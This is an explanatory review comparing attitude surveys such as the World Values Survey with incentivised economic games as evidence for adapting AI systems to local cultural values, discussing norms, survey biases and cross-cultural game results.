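# Survey values and behaviour in economic games as targets for culturally adapted AI

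## Stated values, norms and behaviour, and the games that measure them

Cultural adaptation is the practice of changing an AI system's answers or actions to suit a particular community. This requires evidence of what the community values, and two large bodies of such evidence exist. The first comes from attitude surveys, which record what people say is important or justified. The main one is the World Values Survey (WVS), conducted repeatedly in about a hundred countries. The second comes from experiments in which economists, anthropologists and psychologists have people in many societies play simple games for real money, and record what the players do when a choice reduces their earnings.

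An example with invented figures shows why it can matter whether a designer uses survey answers or behaviour in games. A delivery company operates in countries A and B and gives every courier an AI agent. When a job earns a bonus of 100, the agent of the courier who took the job decides how much to pass on to a second courier who helped, a stranger with no way to object. The company wants the agent to follow local values. In a survey, 80 per cent of people in A and 40 per cent in B say that sharing equally is very important. In an experiment where people divided real money with a stranger, the average gift was 20 out of 100 in A and 45 in B. An engineer using the survey would make the agent more generous in A than in B, while an engineer using the experiment would do the opposite.

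Neither engineer has misread the data. They disagree about what the agent should match.

### Adaptation and its target

Developers have publicly adopted cultural adaptation as a goal. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the things that make AI locally relevant, along with local languages and laws. It allows localisation to affect language or tone, but not to change the substance or balance of the facts. Engineers pursuing this goal still have to find out what the local norms and values are.

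*CALM* (2026) divides the techniques into two main families. Engineers can train the model further on material from or about a culture, or they can leave the model alone and change its instructions at run time, for instance by telling it to answer as a person from Egypt would. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 375 papers, also describes systems that look up cultural information before they answer and systems in which people supply judgements and corrections. With any of these, the engineer needs a target, which is the human data that the adapted system should match. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions derived from the WVS to four AI models, named one of thirteen countries in the prompt, and checked whether the models' answers moved towards those of respondents in that country. The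 target here is a spread of answers, with no single correct one. If 60 per cent of a country's respondents chose "yes", 60 per cent of a perfectly matched model's answers would also be "yes".

Chakraborty and colleagues list predicting survey answers and behaving in line with a culture's values as separate abilities, and the couriers' agent needs the second. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) build their definition of cultural value alignment around that ability in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. Under their definition, a model's responses or behaviour, across many culturally sensitive situations, should match the distribution of value-based judgements in the community. They argue that a target is underspecified until its makers decide whose values it represents, in which situations to observe them, and what to accept as a sign of them. Their review of the human evidence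 used so far covers collections of defensible opinions, answers that models generate for imagined people, social surveys, and records of conversations and ratings, but not games played for real money.

### Four meanings of "a culture's values"

Suppose a researcher returns to country A and studies the division of 100 with a stranger more thoroughly. Most people say the right division is 50 each, but they give 20 on average when they have the money in hand. They guess that other people give 10, and they expect others to disapprove of any gift below 40. Each of these four figures (again invented) could reasonably be taken as what people in A value when they share money, and an agent could match any one of them while missing the other three.

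The 50 is an endorsement. An endorsement in general terms, as in most survey questions, is a stated value. When it concerns the person's own behaviour in a specific situation, researchers tend to call it a personal norm. The 20 is behaviour. The remaining two figures are beliefs about other people, which social psychologists distinguish as descriptive and injunctive norms. A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do, or what members believe most people do. An *injunctive norm* is what people in a group believe others approve or disapprove of.

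The distinction between descriptive norms (what people commonly do) and injunctive norms (what they commonly approve of) goes back to *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). Cialdini and colleagues thought that research on norms had produced muddled results partly because "norm" meant both things. They noted that the two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of. People can use a descriptive norm to judge what is likely to be sensible or effective, while an injunctive norm carries the prospect of reward or punishment from others. In one experiment, they littered the floor of a hospital parking garage with handbills, sweet wrappers and paper cups for some hours and kept it clean for others. Each returning driver found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The litter changed the descriptive norm that drivers could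 see but left the injunctive norm unchanged, since the widely shared view that people ought not to litter did not depend on the state of the floor.

"Descriptive norm" in this usage still covers both what people do (the 20) and what they are thought to do (the 10). Economists who work on norms therefore often speak of *empirical expectations*, a person's beliefs about what others do, and *normative expectations*, beliefs about what others think one should do. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to measure normative expectations. In one procedure, participants read about a person who must divide some money with another and say whether that person should split it about equally. They then guess how many of the other participants said yes, and earn money if the guess is right. The first answer gives the participant's own view, and the second gives their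 belief about everyone else's. In another procedure, participants rate each possible division on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, and are paid if their rating matches the most common one in the group. A participant who privately thinks that keeping everything is fine, but knows that others disapprove, earns more by rating it as inappropriate.

Across a whole population, people's own views can differ from what they believe others think. Researchers call this pluralistic ignorance. For example, 70 people in a village of 100 might privately favour an equal split while each of them believes that only 30 do. A survey of personal opinions and a survey of perceived opinions would then give opposite targets, although both would be accurate.

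Scholars disagree about whether behaviour alone can establish that a norm exists. Some identify norms with recurrent patterns of behaviour, and others only with normative beliefs and expectations. The entry on *Social Norms* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that both kinds of account explain conformity only in part. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, which Charness and colleagues set out, requires that people know a rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on condition that enough others follow it and enough others expect them to. The dispute matters for the idea of a *revealed norm*, a rule of conduct that a researcher infers from what people do when the choice requires them to give something up. If a norm is a pattern of behaviour, gifts of 20 in country A reveal a norm of giving 20. On Bicchieri's definition, the same gifts are compatible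 with a norm of giving 50 that most people break, or with no norm at all.

### Four games and the selfish player

The experiment in the invented case was an incentivised game, which has fixed rules and in which choices decide how much real money each participant receives. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a simplification of real encounters that keeps only the critical features, such as who can exploit whom and who can respond.

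Researchers usually compare the results with the choice a purely selfish player would make. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, call the assumption behind this benchmark the selfishness axiom: people try to maximise their own material gains and expect everybody else to do the same. The expectation matters whenever one player moves before another. In game theory, a rational player has consistent preferences and acts on them, so a rational player need not be selfish. As Thielmann and colleagues point out, somebody who prefers that a stranger should have the money is rational in giving it away. To predict selfish choices, researchers must also assume that players care only about their own money.

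In the *dictator game*, the simplest of the four, only one person decides. The dictator receives a sum *e* and chooses how much of it, *g*, to give to a recipient, who cannot refuse. The dictator ends with *e* − *g* and the recipient with *g*. If the sum is 10 and the gift is 3, the dictator keeps 7 and the recipient gets 3. A selfish dictator gives nothing and keeps the 10. Of the four games, this one most resembles the position of the couriers' agent.

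In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a share of a sum to a responder, who knows the size of the whole sum and can veto the split. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, because it is better than nothing. A selfish proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount the rules allow, which is 1 if the money comes in whole units. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to take 8 away from the proposer. Many experimenters ask responders to decide in advance on every offer they might receive. This procedure, called the strategy method, shows the lowest offer each person would accept, even if nobody makes a low offer.

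The *public goods game* needs a group. Each of *N* players receives a sum *e* and decides, usually at the same moment as the others, how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor *m*, larger than 1 but smaller than *N*, and shares it out equally, regardless of who put in what. A player who contributes *c* to a fund that totals *C* therefore ends with

*e* − *c* + (*m*/*N*) × *C*.

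Four players each start with 10 and can contribute to a fund that doubles and is split equally among them. If all contribute everything, the fund grows from 40 to 80 and each player leaves with 20. If nobody contributes, each leaves with 10. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the fund grows from 30 to 60 and each player receives 15, but the fourth also keeps the original 10 and leaves with 25. A player gets back only half of each unit they contribute, whatever the others do, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But four selfish players end up with half of what they could have had.

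Henrich and colleagues also used a version in which the fund starts full and players may withdraw limited amounts before the experimenter enlarges and divides the remainder. A selfish player withdraws as much as possible. In a common extension, players see what the others contributed and may then pay to reduce another player's earnings. For example, spending one unit might remove three from someone who gave nothing. A selfish player who will not meet the group again never does this, because it brings no money in return. The rules also permit *antisocial punishment*, which means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

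*Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) describes the standard form of the *trust game*, in which an investor and a trustee each start with a sum of money. The investor may send any part of hers to the trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, typically by three. The trustee then returns as much or as little of it as he likes. If both start with 10 and the investor sends 6, the trustee receives 18 and holds 28. If he returns 9, she finishes with 13 and he with 19, so both gain. If he returns nothing, she finishes with 4. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and a selfish investor who expects this sends nothing, so both finish with 10. Researchers commonly treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness, but a choice in any of these games can reflect a mix of the player's preferences,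 her beliefs about the other player and her sense of what is proper.

### Why the money is real and the players are anonymous

Telling an interviewer that she is generous costs a respondent no money. She may overstate her generosity to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, or to think well of herself. In an incentivised game, a dictator who wants to look more generous than he is has to give away money he would rather keep. Thielmann and colleagues add that careless or random answers also cost participants money, which gives them a reason to pay attention. These financial consequences are economists' main reason for treating a choice in a game as a revealed preference and a questionnaire answer as only a stated one.

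The argument depends on participants caring about the sums at stake. Research budgets go further in poor countries, and Bartoš and Levely report that experimenters there often pay a day's wages or more. Researchers who work with children sometimes pay in goods instead of cash, and a study of bargaining within Tanzanian households did the same because spouses could not easily redistribute goods afterwards.

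Anonymity helps keep players' relationships and reputations from influencing their choices. If the recipient knew who the dictator was, a gift of 5 might be a bid for future favours, repayment of a debt or a precaution against gossip. Henrich and colleagues kept players anonymous to one another for this sort of reason, and had them play the public goods game only once so that nobody could reward or punish a partner in a later round. However, players in such experiments are usually not anonymous to the experimenter. This problem is greatest where many participants cannot read, since a researcher may have to sit with each of them to explain the task, and people who are being watched want to look good. Bartoš and Levely recommend giving participants as much privacy as possible when they make their decisions. They recommend the same for the payout, on ethical grounds, because visible differences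 in winnings can cause jealousy, pressure to share, or shaming in a small community after the researchers have left.

A difference in behaviour between two societies is informative only if people in both understood the game in the same way. Experimenters therefore have a second translator turn the local instructions back into the original language to check that the meaning survived. They also test comprehension before play and let people who are uncomfortable with written numbers use real banknotes. The instructions mostly avoid loaded words, so participants put money into "account A" and are not told that they are cooperating. Neutral wording keeps the experimenter from suggesting an interpretation, but players can still decide for themselves which everyday situation the game resembles, and people in two countries may well decide differently.

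## How attitude surveys turn answers into cultural values

A survey respondent has to interpret a question and then express an opinion as a number on a scale that somebody else designed. Researchers average these numbers across a country and often combine several averages into one score. An engineer who uses that score as a cultural target inherits all the choices the researchers made in producing it.

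### From the interview to the national average

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981, and new waves follow about every five years. According to the WVS documentation of its data up to 2022, the target population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. In the 2017–2022 wave, national teams had to draw random samples with an effective size of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people.

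The required sample size is an "effective" one because interviewers save on travel by visiting several homes in one area. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so interviewing ten of them provides less information than interviewing ten people from all over the country, and the team has to interview more people to compensate. With an effective sample of 1,200, an estimate that half the population agrees with something has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Teams sometimes fall short of the rule. In a group of 16 countries in the 2017 round of the European Values Study, a sister survey with the same size requirement, 8 planned samples that were too small, according to documentation for the joint EVS/WVS dataset.

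Most respondents answer an interviewer face to face, but in the 2017–2022 wave the American team used the web and the telephone, and the Australian and Japanese teams used the web and the post. Any difference between Japan and a country that used face-to-face interviews may therefore partly reflect whether people answered in private or gave their answers to a stranger.

Many of the questions are very general. In one group, which the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* reproduces, the interviewer names something, such as abortion or homosexuality, and asks whether it can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between. The respondent picks a number from 1 (never) to 10 (always) on a card. Someone who picks 4 for abortion may be thinking of a medical emergency or of a couple who want no more children, but the dataset contains only the 4. (Other researchers combine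 similar questions, about matters such as cheating on taxes, into an index of civic norms.)

The analyst then averages the answers, which can hide how widely they vary. Suppose 100 people answer the abortion question in each of two invented countries. In country C, 50 choose 5 and 50 choose 6. In country D, 50 choose 1 and 50 choose 10. Both countries have a mean of 5.5. An AI system that matches the mean would give a hesitant answer from the middle of the scale, which would suit almost everybody in C and nobody in D. Using the full distribution avoids this problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept each answer's share of respondents when they turned WVS results into training data.

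### From averages to a map

The best-known product of the WVS is the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places each country at a point on two dimensions. To make it, researchers start with each country's average answer to each of ten questions. They standardise these averages so that, on each question, 0 is the average across countries and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Factor analysis is a technique for finding columns that rise and fall together. In countries where people find abortion easier to justify, for example, they also tend to express less national pride and to attach less importance to God. The analyst replaces such a group of columns with a single underlying variable, called a factor. Each question has a *loading*, which here is its correlation with the factor, and the loadings determine the weights in a sum:

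*F* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*z*₁₀

Here *F* is the country's score on the factor, each *z* is its standardised average on one question, and each *w* is that question's weight. According to the Denver page, the analysts use varimax rotation, which turns the two axes so that, as far as possible, each question loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the other.

Researchers name the factors this procedure produces by looking at which questions load on each. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the dimension from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values concerns how important religious doctrine is in a society. The dimension from *survival* to *self-expression* values concerns how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. Questions about homosexuality and about whether most people can be trusted belong to this second dimension.

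The same two dimensions emerged when researchers repeated the analysis with 23 additional countries, according to *Exploring the Unknown*, a paper that predicted where countries not yet in the survey would fall on the map. The two dimensions account for more than 70 per cent of the cross-national variance in the ten questions, according to a summary of the map on the website of KTH, a Swedish university. This figure covers only differences between national averages, because averaging removed the disagreement among people in the same country.

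A position on the map is also hard to use as a target for an AI system. A self-expression score of 1.5 means that a country is well above the average for the countries in the analysis, but it does not show what share of the population accepts homosexuality. Countries with different answers to the individual questions can have the same score.

### Hofstede's employees and Schwartz's teachers

Engineers who adapt AI systems also use two other sets of scores, based on quite different questions and samples. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used questionnaires that IBM employees in 40 countries had filled in about their work. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) describes how he derived four dimensions from 183 questions. Individualism became the most famous of these, and six questions dominate its score. Wanting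 a job that leaves enough time for personal or family life counts strongly towards individualism (loading 0.86), and wanting opportunities for training counts strongly against it (−0.82).

Heine and colleagues see no good reason to treat an interest in training as a sign of collectivism. They add that Hofstede's factor analysis rested on only 40 data points, one for each country, and that individualism correlates at −0.67 with power distance, which is supposed to be a separate dimension. They suspect that the individualism scale became popular because its ranking, with the United States as the most individualistic country, matches what people already believed. However, all of Hofstede's respondents worked for one company, so differences between employers could not distort the comparison. The current version of the questionnaire covers six dimensions.

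Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, asked instead about 56 abstract values, such as "self-discipline" and "enjoying life", and recruited mainly schoolteachers and university students. He analysed individuals and countries separately, using ten basic values to describe individuals and seven dimensions to compare countries. Some of the national results are surprising. The United States ranked above Japan on conservatism, and Chinese samples endorsed mastery, which includes "independent" and "choosing own goals", more than any other samples. Heine and colleagues complain that nobody can tell whether such results are discoveries or errors without evidence from outside the questionnaire.

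### Flattering answers and extreme answers

Much of the research on such errors uses personality questionnaires, because researchers can compare people's answers about a trait like conscientiousness with their behaviour. Value surveys use the same kind of rating scales, so the errors could affect them too.

Social desirability bias distorts comparisons between countries when it is stronger in some than in others. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) reports a strong halo bias, a tendency to rate oneself well on every trait, in American answers. After a correction for this bias, Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness.

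People also differ in how they use a scale, whatever the question. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, gave 57 seven-point items to more than 5,000 high-school students. Students in Sendai and Taipei chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and U.S. students chose the ends of the scale more often than the other three groups did.

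A tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale can change a country's average even when opinions are identical. Suppose that in each of two countries 80 per cent of people agree with a statement and 20 per cent disagree. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the first country express agreement with a 4 and disagreement with a 2, which gives a mean of 3.6. People in the second use 5 and 1, which gives a mean of 4.2, so an analyst would conclude that people there agree more.

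A habit of choosing extreme answers is hard to distinguish from extreme opinions. To separate the two, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, asked 2,965 students to rate themselves and 30 fictional people described in short sketches. Everyone read about the same 30 people, so a group that gave more extreme ratings had to be using the scale differently. The samples differed clearly in this respect, and the differences correlated with their average self-ratings. Correcting for response style changed the ranking of countries on conscientiousness and its correlations with outside criteria.

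### The same question in another language

The WVS team writes its master questionnaire in English. National teams must translate it into every language that at least 15 per cent of the population speaks, and a central team monitors the translations. Speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language.

Even a faithful translation can fail to produce a comparable question. Comparable questions require *measurement invariance*, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as measuring the same construct in the same way across different groups. Two people who hold a value equally strongly should be equally likely to give each answer, wherever they live. A question that breaks this rule shows *differential item functioning*. For example, WVS interviewers ask people how proud they are to be French, or whatever their nationality is. In a language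 whose word for nationality refers to ethnic descent, a member of a minority hears a different question from the one a French citizen hears.

Researchers test for invariance by checking whether answers to the questions are related to one another in the same way within each country. The factor analysis behind the map cannot test this because it uses only national averages. *World Values Survey: the possibilities and limitations in analyzing the consolidation potential of a territory* is a review of Russian studies that draws on the fifth to seventh waves. It concludes that cultures interpret values differently, which limits the comparisons that the data allow.

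### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

A man who is 175 centimetres tall may call himself tall in one country and short in another. Heine and colleagues argue that people also judge their own independence or sense of duty against those around them, and call this the *reference-group effect*.

Suppose that people answer with their true level of a trait, such as independence, minus a fraction *k* of their country's average level. If the true national averages are 6 and 4 and *k* is one half, the average answers are 3 and 2, which is half of the real difference. If *k* is 1, the average answers are the same in both countries. A survey can still identify the more independent people within each country, because everyone there subtracts the same amount.

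Psychologists widely believed that East Asians were more collectivistic and North Americans more individualistic, but of 76 published comparisons on rating scales, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the other, about what chance would produce. To investigate this mismatch, Heine and colleagues showed a standard questionnaire to 14 North American academics who specialised in Japan and had spent an average of 24 years there. On all 23 items, the academics' opinions on balance agreed with the common belief.

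Next, the researchers gave three versions of the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. With the usual wording, the evidence for the expected difference was weak. When participants had to compare themselves with people from the other country, the Canadians rated themselves as much more independent and the Japanese rated themselves as much more interdependent, meaning more attached to their relationships and groups. When they compared themselves with their compatriots, the difference in independence disappeared and the Canadians rated themselves as more interdependent than the Japanese did.

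Heine and colleagues acknowledge that someone who believes a false stereotype about Japan would produce the same results. They therefore pooled answers from more than 1,700 people, mostly students, who had filled in the ordinary version. Canadians of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than Canadians of Asian descent, and Japanese who had spent time in the West showed the same pattern compared with those who had not. The pattern did not hold between the two countries, as Canadians scored higher than Japanese on both scales. This supports the idea that people who share a country share a standard. But in the simple model above, comparison with neighbours can shrink a difference but not reverse it, so the higher Canadian score on interdependence probably needs another explanation, such as a greater readiness to agree with flattering statements.

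Two later tests were less favourable. In *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries*, Mõttus and colleagues used their fictional people to look for differing standards. Respondents with a strict standard should give low ratings to both themselves and the fictional people, but the average ratings of the two were not consistently related across samples, and the team found only modest support for the effect. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* uses the WVS and another international survey to show that people in richer countries place themselves in higher social classes. If respondents compared themselves only with compatriots, a country's wealth should make no difference to these answers. This rules out a *k* of 1 for social class, but not a smaller value, and Heine and colleagues had already said that comparison is only one influence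 on an answer. They also expected it to affect some questions less than others. A question about whether abortion is justifiable may be one of these, because it does not ask respondents to describe themselves.

In the Canadian and Japanese data, nationality accounted for about 2 per cent of the variance in independence, and the other 98 per cent lay among people of the same country. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Canadian would outscore a randomly chosen Japanese person about 59 times in 100. The true difference may be larger, because the reference-group effect would shrink the measured one, and questions about religion or sexuality may divide countries more sharply. Still, the map's two dimensions can explain much of the variation between countries but little of the variation among individuals. If a tenth of all variation in some answer lay between countries, two dimensions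 that explained 70 per cent of that tenth would account for only 7 per cent of the total.

### Conscientious nations and accurate clocks

In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) compared published national averages of conscientiousness with indicators from outside the questionnaires, such as the speed of postal workers, the accuracy of clocks in banks, national wealth and life expectancy. The averages came from three sources: people's ratings of themselves, their ratings of someone they knew, and their descriptions of a typical compatriot. The measurements of postal workers and clocks came from Levine and Norenzayan's earlier study of the pace of life in large cities in 31 countries.

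Descriptions of the typical compatriot correlated with the behavioural indicators at 0.61 on average, while the average correlations for ratings of oneself and of acquaintances ranged from −0.43 to 0.06. People's beliefs about what others in their country are like, which resemble the descriptive norms of the previous section, were thus a better guide to behaviour than their combined self-descriptions. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Conscientiousness vs. working hard* (2019), Heckman, Jagelka and Kautz report a similar mismatch for South Korea, which ranks second to last in conscientiousness and first in hours worked.

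Clock accuracy and working hours may be poor evidence of a nation's character. Hours worked also depend on wages and labour law. Mõttus, Allik and Realo (2010), in *An attempt to validate national mean scores of Conscientiousness*, object that very few people look after bank clocks, and that nobody has explained how a conscientious population would make them more accurate. They add that a relationship found among individuals can reverse when countries are compared. For example, unhappy people are more likely to take their own lives, but suicide rates are higher in countries where people are happier on average. Using 18 national indicators rather than a handful, they found that conscientiousness scores were related to most of them, and that the components of conscientiousness, such as orderliness and competence, showed very different patterns.

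The dispute is about how people describe themselves, and it doesn't settle how well surveys record what they endorse. People in a country may sincerely value punctuality even if their clocks run slow. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan's result gives engineers a reason not to predict a nation's behaviour from its average self-ratings.

### What surveys reach that games do not

Much of the evidence against survey comparisons comes from students, but the WVS uses national samples, which include older people, rural people and people who never went to university. The societies it covers hold nearly 95 per cent of the world's population. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports over 450,000 respondents and lists immigration, climate change, gender equality and support for democracy among the topics. Games in which strangers divide money could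 not reveal what a society thinks about most of these. Large national samples also allow analysts to look separately at groups such as older women or religious minorities, which matters because so much of the variation lies within countries.

Repeating the surveys also helps, because whatever distorts a country's answers in one wave may distort them similarly in the next. A change over time can therefore be informative even when the level is doubtful. The WVS team reports that countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, while populations that became richer and better educated moved towards secular and self-expression values. The team calls this an "emancipatory moral progression", a moral judgement that the survey answers cannot establish. The eighth wave began in January 2024, and the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page gives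 2026 as its planned end.

Surveys directly record what people endorse, which a gift in a dictator game does not establish. To improve the wording of surveys, Heine and colleagues recommend concrete questions with objective answer options, such as "at least twice a day" instead of "strongly agree". They cite earlier research by Peng, Nisbett and Wong, in which Chinese and American ratings of abstract values had almost no relation to the predictions of experts on the two cultures. When the researchers presented the same values in concrete scenarios, the answers matched the experts' predictions.

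## Bargaining and sharing games in different societies

Much of the evidence on how societies differ in games played for real money comes from the ultimatum game, in which a responder can veto the proposer's split of a sum. Until the late 1990s nearly all the players were university students, and they behaved similarly across countries. Proposers offered 40 to 50 per cent on average, most often exactly half, and responders frequently refused offers below 20 per cent.

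Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran a bargaining game and a market game in the four cities. Results in the market game converged on the theoretical equilibrium everywhere, but results in the bargaining game differed between countries. Because the market results were similar, the team could argue that translation, currency and the experimenters were unlikely to have caused the bargaining differences. In the first round of bargaining, students in Pittsburgh and Tokyo offered 45 per cent on average and students in Jerusalem 36 per cent, but an equal split was the most common offer in all three cities.

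### The Machiguenga

Henrich (2000), in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, ran the game with the Machiguenga, who live by gardening, hunting and fishing in the Peruvian Amazon. He explained the rules in Spanish, and a bilingual schoolteacher repeated them in Machiguenga. Each player had to answer practice questions correctly before playing for 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from a logging or oil company. Henrich turned away several people who still did not understand the rules after half an hour or more.

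He then repeated the procedure with anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles, who divided $160, also about 2.3 days' pay for them. Like the Machiguenga players, they belonged to a community of about 70 adults and already knew the experimenter. The students offered 48 per cent on average, and the Machiguenga offered 26 per cent. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15 per cent. Ten of the 21 Machiguenga offers were 20 per cent or less, and responders refused only one of those ten.

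Several Machiguenga told Henrich that they would accept any money, however much the proposer kept. They seemed to think it was bad luck to be the responder, and did not feel cheated. The few proposers who offered half had all had unusually close contact with Westerners, especially missionaries. They called an equal split fair, but were sure that their neighbours would have accepted less. Responders in Los Angeles said that they would refuse unfair offers, by which they usually meant less than 25 per cent. Few Machiguenga seem to have shared their expectation of a fair offer.

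### Fifteen small-scale societies

An odd result from one community could have been an accident. In 1997 a research network funded by the MacArthur Foundation brought together twelve field researchers, ten of them anthropologists, to run the same games elsewhere. Henrich and colleagues reported the combined results in 2005. The sample consisted of three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small-scale farmers, in twelve countries. 564 pairs played the ultimatum game, once and anonymously, for at least a day's local wage.

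The table gives the results for nine of the fifteen groups. Offers are percentages of the sum, and a low offer is 20 per cent or less.

| Society | Average offer | Most common offers | Offers refused | Low offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57 | 50 | 4 of 20 (invented) | 3 of 8 (invented) |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48 | 40 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44 | 50 | 2 of 56 | none made |
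| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43 | 30 | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38 | 40 | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37 | 50, 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33 | 20, 50 | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26 | 15, 25 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25 | 25 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to well over half, a much wider range than among students. Responders' behaviour varied at least as much. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were 30 per cent or less, while the Hadza refused 9 of 21 low offers. Au and Gnau responders refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half, which neither selfishness nor a dislike of receiving too little can explain.

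Some of these figures carry little information. No Orma proposer made a low offer, so it is unknown how Orma responders would treat one. In Lamalera, the researcher showed responders made-up offers to test whether they would refuse low ones. He also used packs of cigarettes instead of cash so that the experiment would not look like gambling. Two groups of Mongolian herders, the Torguud and the Kazakhs, contributed only ten pairs each.

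Researchers also ran public goods games, in which a player does best by letting the others contribute, in six of the field populations. The Machiguenga left an average of 22 per cent in the common fund, while students in Michigan, playing under the same rules with the same experimenters, left 43 per cent. The Aché contributed 65 per cent, the Orma 58 and the Tsimane 54.

The distributions behind these averages also differ. A third of the Michigan students gave nothing and a quarter gave everything. Almost all Aché and Tsimane players gave something in between. A quarter of the Orma gave everything, and all of them gave something. In southern Chile, Mapuche farmers contributed 34 per cent and their non-Mapuche neighbours, the Huinca, contributed 58 per cent, but each group had only twelve players, so the difference could be due to chance.

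### Generosity or fear of refusal

A proposer who offers 40 per cent may want to be fair, or may fear that the responder will refuse less. To separate the two motives, Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned proposers the most money. If responders accept an offer of *x* per cent with probability *p*(*x*), a proposer can expect to earn

(100 − *x*) × *p*(*x*).

For example, a proposer dividing 100 earns 60 by offering 40 if everybody accepts. Offering 10 also earns 60 on average if two in three responders accept, since two thirds of 90 is 60. In every group where the team could estimate the most profitable offer, proposers offered more than that, although for the Hadza and some of the Sangu, a people of Tanzania, the difference was too small to be certain of.

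Dislike of risk does not seem to explain such caution, even though a high offer is safer. To make their offers out of dislike of risk, even the Shona of Zimbabwe, the least extreme of the groups that clearly offered too much, would have had to value a 50% chance of winning $9 at no more than four cents. When researchers measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu, both groups liked gambles, and their attitudes did not predict their offers.

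Proposers did not know how often responders would refuse, and this uncertainty fits the data better. In six groups, the average offer was just above the highest offer that a very pessimistic proposer would expect to be refused. A high ultimatum offer is therefore weak evidence of generosity.

In the dictator game, unlike the ultimatum game, the recipient cannot refuse the offer. The Orma gave an average of 31 per cent of the stake, the Tsimane 32 per cent and the Hadza 20 per cent. These gifts were between 60 and 86 per cent of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game. People in these societies evidently gave for reasons other than fear of refusal.

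### Markets and cooperation

The researchers ranked the societies on several features of economic life to see what might explain the differences in offers. One ranking, *payoffs to cooperation*, was based on how much people's livelihood depends on working with others outside their immediate family. The Machiguenga and Tsimane ranked lowest because each family provides for itself. The people of Lamalera ranked highest because they hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more.

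*Market integration* is a ranking of societies by how often their people buy and sell. Hadza life would change little if markets disappeared, whereas the Orma regularly trade livestock and work for wages. Because this ranking correlated with the rankings for settlement size and political complexity, the team averaged all three into one index, aggregate market integration.

The ranking procedure was unusual. The fieldworkers stood in a line, and each compared the society they had studied with those of the two people beside them. They swapped places until nobody needed to move. The team then fitted this equation to the average ultimatum offers:

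average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 0.012 × (market integration)

Lamalera scored 7 on cooperation and 9 on markets, for which the equation predicts an average offer of 52 per cent; the actual average was 57 per cent. The Machiguenga scored 1 and 4.5, which gives a prediction of 34 per cent, and their actual average was 26 per cent. Together the two measures accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in average offers between societies.

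That percentage is not very stable. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a short 2001 report on the same project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, gave it as 68 per cent. That report used market integration alone instead of the combined index, and some of the offers changed between the two publications. The average for the Aché, for instance, fell from 51 to 48 per cent. The published rankings vary too. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) puts the Shona at 5 on payoffs to cooperation, while the table in the 2005 article has 1, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

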